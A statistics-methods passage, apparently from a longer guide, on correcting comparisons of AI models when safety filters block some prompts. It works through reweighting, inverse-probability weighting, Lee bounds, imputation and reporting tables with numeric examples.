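This answer is correct and changes which model comes out ahead, but it is imprecise. If the prompts are a sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47.7% to 54.3%, partly because each of the 80 remaining people prompts now counts two and a half times.

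Reweighting works here because B's filter blocked prompts about people at random, so the ones it let through resemble the ones it blocked. Manski points out that the observed data can't refute the assumption of such a resemblance, because they contain nothing about the missing results. In the earlier variant, where B's filter blocked the pictures B drew badly, reweighting gave a figure 4.5 points too low.

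Reweighting can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the filter mostly blocks crowd scenes, where A's skill at drawing faces matters less, and A would have won only 45% of the blocked people prompts. A's true win rate is then 47.4%. Dropping the blocked prompts gives 47.7%, which is almost right, while reweighting gives 51.0% and wrongly makes A the winner. The evaluator has the same 880 results as in the original example, so they can't tell which case applies.

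*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It estimates the quality of a language model's answers from the few that users rate, and reweights the ratings by topic because dissatisfied users respond more often. The method makes what the paper calls "a strong assumption", that within a topic, whether a user leaves a rating does not depend on the answer's quality.

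More detailed labels make the assumption more plausible, since blocked and surviving portraits of politicians probably have more in common than blocked and surviving pictures of people in general. But they also leave fewer surviving prompts of each type, and eventually none. If B's filter had blocked all 200 prompts about people, no weighting could have made up for the loss. The high-school biology questions that Fable 5's filter blocked in June 2026 pose this problem.

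Merging the empty type with another one hides the lack of data on it. If the evaluator treated people prompts as ordinary ones, A's estimated win rate would be 45%, because that is its rate on ordinary prompts. Applying worst-case bounds to the empty type alone is more honest and gives a range from 36% to 56%.

The two methods can also be combined. Opus 5's filter blocked 176 puzzles in *EnigmaForge*, including all 120 formal ones. Worst-case bounds on all 176 put its unfiltered score between 0.57 and 0.87. If Opus 5 would have done about as well on the other 56 as on the puzzles it answered, the bounds are needed only for the formal ones, and the range narrows to 0.65 to 0.85.

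### Inverse-probability weighting

Reweighting by type is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting, which weights each kept prompt by 1 divided by its probability of being kept. In the example, ordinary prompts have a probability of 1 and a weight of 1, and people prompts have a probability of 0.4 and a weight of 2.5. A's weighted total is 360 × 1 + 60 × 2.5 = 510 wins out of 1,000, or 51.0% again.

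The general form of weighting is useful when many features affect blocking, such as subject, language and length. The evaluator fits a statistical model that predicts each prompt's probability of passing the filter, then weights each prompt that passed by the inverse of that probability. A prompt with a 2% chance of passing would count 50 times, so a few unusual prompts can dominate the result.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) develops this approach for classifiers that may decline to answer. It estimates the score a classifier would have earned "had it not been allowed to abstain", which corresponds closely to unfiltered quality. The paper gives the example of a customer who tests the free versions of two image-recognition services, which reject some pictures, to decide which paid version to buy.

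Choe and colleagues' method requires that abstaining be unrelated to the score among inputs with the same recorded features, and that every input have some chance of being answered. They show that the first condition holds for their programs if the test data are new, because a program's abstentions can't depend on correct labels it hasn't been given.

Correcting for blocked prompts requires that every prompt have some chance of producing a picture and that, for a given prompt, blocking be unrelated to the picture's quality. Safety filters tend to violate one of these conditions. An input filter reacts only to the prompt, so its decision is unrelated to how well the model draws on that attempt, but if it blocks the same prompt every time, that prompt never produces a picture. An output filter may let the prompt through on another attempt, but it reacts to the picture, and a badly drawn picture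 may be more likely both to trigger the filter and to lose the comparison. Grouping prompts by type lets answered prompts stand in for blocked ones of the same type, but this assumes that the two are alike.

Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators or other policymakers may need to ensure that a system has some chance of answering in safety-critical uses. For a safety filter, that could mean letting a small random share of blocked prompts through for approved evaluators.

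A "doubly robust" estimate combines a model of which scores are missing with a model that predicts those scores. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either model is right, but it does not correct for gaps that depend on the missing scores themselves. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) tested such an estimate in simulations. When gaps depended only on recorded features, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 95.1% of runs. When gaps depended on the outcome, the intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 runs, even with both models correctly specified.

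### Lee bounds

A side-by-side comparison sends every prompt to both systems. In other tests, each system receives different prompts, as when a company randomly assigns visitors to system A or system B. The evaluator then doesn't know whether B's filter would have blocked a given prompt that went to A.

Economists face a similar problem with wages, which they can observe only for people with jobs. Lee developed a method for this problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008; final version 2009), a study of Job Corps, an American training programme that assigned applicants at random. The programme changed who had a job as well as what they earned, so a simple comparison of wages could mislead. The results of Lee's method are now known as Lee bounds.

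Suppose A and B each receive 1,000 different prompts from the same pool, and raters grade each answer from 0 to 100. A answers all its prompts and B answers 880. About 12% of A's answers are therefore to prompts that B's filter would have blocked, but the evaluator can't tell which ones. Lee's method removes A's best 12% of answers to get a lower limit on its average for prompts that both would answer, then restores them and removes the worst 12% to get an upper limit. If A's grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the limits are 44 and 56. If B's answers average 52, A's lead on those prompts is between −8 and +4 points.

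In general, the share of answers to remove from the system with more answers is the difference in coverage divided by the higher coverage. Lee's bounds can be much narrower than worst-case bounds, particularly when scores have a wide range. In the Job Corps study, worst-case bounds ran from about −75% to +80% for the programme's effect on wages four years after applicants entered the study. Lee's method rejected effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, after allowing for chance.

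Lee's method is more precise because it assumes monotonicity, meaning that every prompt that gets past B's filter would also get past A's. If the two filters block equally often, monotonicity implies that they block the same prompts, so the method removes nothing and gives a single figure instead of bounds. But two filters could each block 5% of prompts without blocking any of the same ones. DALL-E 3 blocked pictures of people most often, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked art most often, so neither filter was a stricter version of the other.

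Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, found that the monotonicity assumption failed in Job Corps too, and developed a version of the bounds that requires it only among people with similar characteristics. With this version, B's filter could be stricter about people and A's stricter about weapons, provided the evaluator trims each subject separately. Lee also describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't require monotonicity, but it trims both groups and works only if their coverage adds up to more than 100%.

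Each Job Corps applicant was either in the programme or out of it, so researchers could check monotonicity only indirectly, using applicants' recorded characteristics. An evaluator can check it directly by sending some prompts to both systems, and a single prompt that passes B's filter but not A's disproves it. If all the prompts go to both systems, the evaluator knows which ones both answer and doesn't need Lee's method. In either case, the result covers only the prompts that both systems answer and doesn't estimate unfiltered quality.

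No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used inverse-probability weighting or Lee bounds to correct a comparison for refused prompts. The nearest example of weighting is *RAW* (2026), which estimates how a refusal affects whether users continue a conversation. It compares refused and answered versions of similar requests, so it treats refusals as the cause under study rather than as missing results. It also shows that a deployed model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another, which weighting requires.

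### Filling in missing answers

The best correction is to obtain the withheld pictures. If raters could see the 120 missing pictures from B's model, A would win 90 of those comparisons and B would win 30. A's total would then be 510 out of 1,000, and calculating it would require no assumption about which prompts the filter blocked.

Raters would not need to see all 120. A random sample of 40 would estimate A's overall win rate to within about 1.3 points either way, compared with a 12-point range from worst-case bounds. The sample has to be random because a company could otherwise choose the pictures that make its model look better.

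Few evaluators can get unfiltered answers to blocked prompts. Anyone can switch off the filter on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, and developers who use Gemini can adjust some of its filters. For most commercial models, only the company and the customers it approves can use a less restricted version. Anthropic could publish scores for Mythos 5, the unfiltered counterpart of Fable 5, but outsiders testing Fable 5 could not reproduce them. A company that supplies unfiltered answers should confirm that they come from the same model and settings as the filtered ones.

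A weaker model is a poor stand-in because it may fall furthest behind on the prompts that the filter blocks, as Opus 4.8 apparently did on Terminal-Bench. In the 1,000-prompt example, if A beat the stand-in on 90% of the blocked prompts, A's overall win rate would be 52.8%. That figure fairly measures the service with a fallback, but it overstates A's advantage over B's own model.

Evaluators can also replace refusals with the same model's typical answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, leaves refusals out of its main analysis and then, as a check, replaces them with the most common answer to the same question. It combines this check with other analysis choices, producing 48 versions of the analysis. The check is useful for multiple-choice questions that a model refuses only occasionally. However, it assumes that the refused attempts would have matched the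 usual answer, and it can make a model look more consistent than it is.

### What to report

Readers can apply most of these methods themselves if the evaluator publishes the necessary counts. The table below gives these counts for the 1,000-prompt example, with invented test conditions.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | A's unfiltered win rate over all 1,000 prompts |
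| Blocks by A's filter | 0 of 800 ordinary prompts; 0 of 200 people prompts |
| Blocks by B's filter | 0 of 800 ordinary prompts; 120 of 200 people prompts (60%) |
| Answers missing for other reasons | 0 after retries |
| Prompts dropped | 120 (12%), leaving 880 |
| A's win rate on the shared kept set | 47.7% (ordinary 45%, people 75%) |
| A's win rate with blocks as failures | 54.0% |
| Worst-case bounds on the target | 42.0% to 54.0% |
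| Estimate reweighted by prompt type | 51.0%, if blocks were random within each type |
| Filter settings and attempts | Default settings; one attempt per prompt, with retries only after technical errors |
| Interface | Each company's API |
| Model versions and test dates | A version 2 and B version 3; 2–3 November 2026 |

Publishing only the 47.7% would make B look better, while publishing only the 54.0% would favour A. With both figures and the bounds, readers can see that the choice between A and B depends on how the evaluator handles 120 pictures of people. Readers can also use the separate win rates for each type to calculate a result for their own mix of prompts. A company that never needs pictures of people could use the 45% and choose B.

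If space is short, the most important figures to report are the number of prompts, how many each filter blocked, how many were dropped, and the win rate on those kept. Readers can use these to calculate the worst-case bounds and test whether the dropped prompts could have changed the winner.

The counts depend on the rule for recognising a block. Companies use different codes, and *JudgeSense* warns that software that recognises only one company's code will report a refusal rate of zero for all the others. When Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", the search missed 20 of Llama 3.1's trained refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Leaving these out would have reduced the ratio between its refusal rates for North Koreans and Americans from 1.76 to 1.15. They also recommend a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer the question.

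A comparison of many models should use one shared set of prompts for its main ranking and report the excluded prompts separately. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, two of which involved veterinary medicine and triggered refusals from some companies' systems. Huang bases the main results on the same 18 dilemmas for every model and reports the other two separately. Huang also treats the model version, request settings and date as part of the system under test, which is sensible because a company can change its filter without changing the model.
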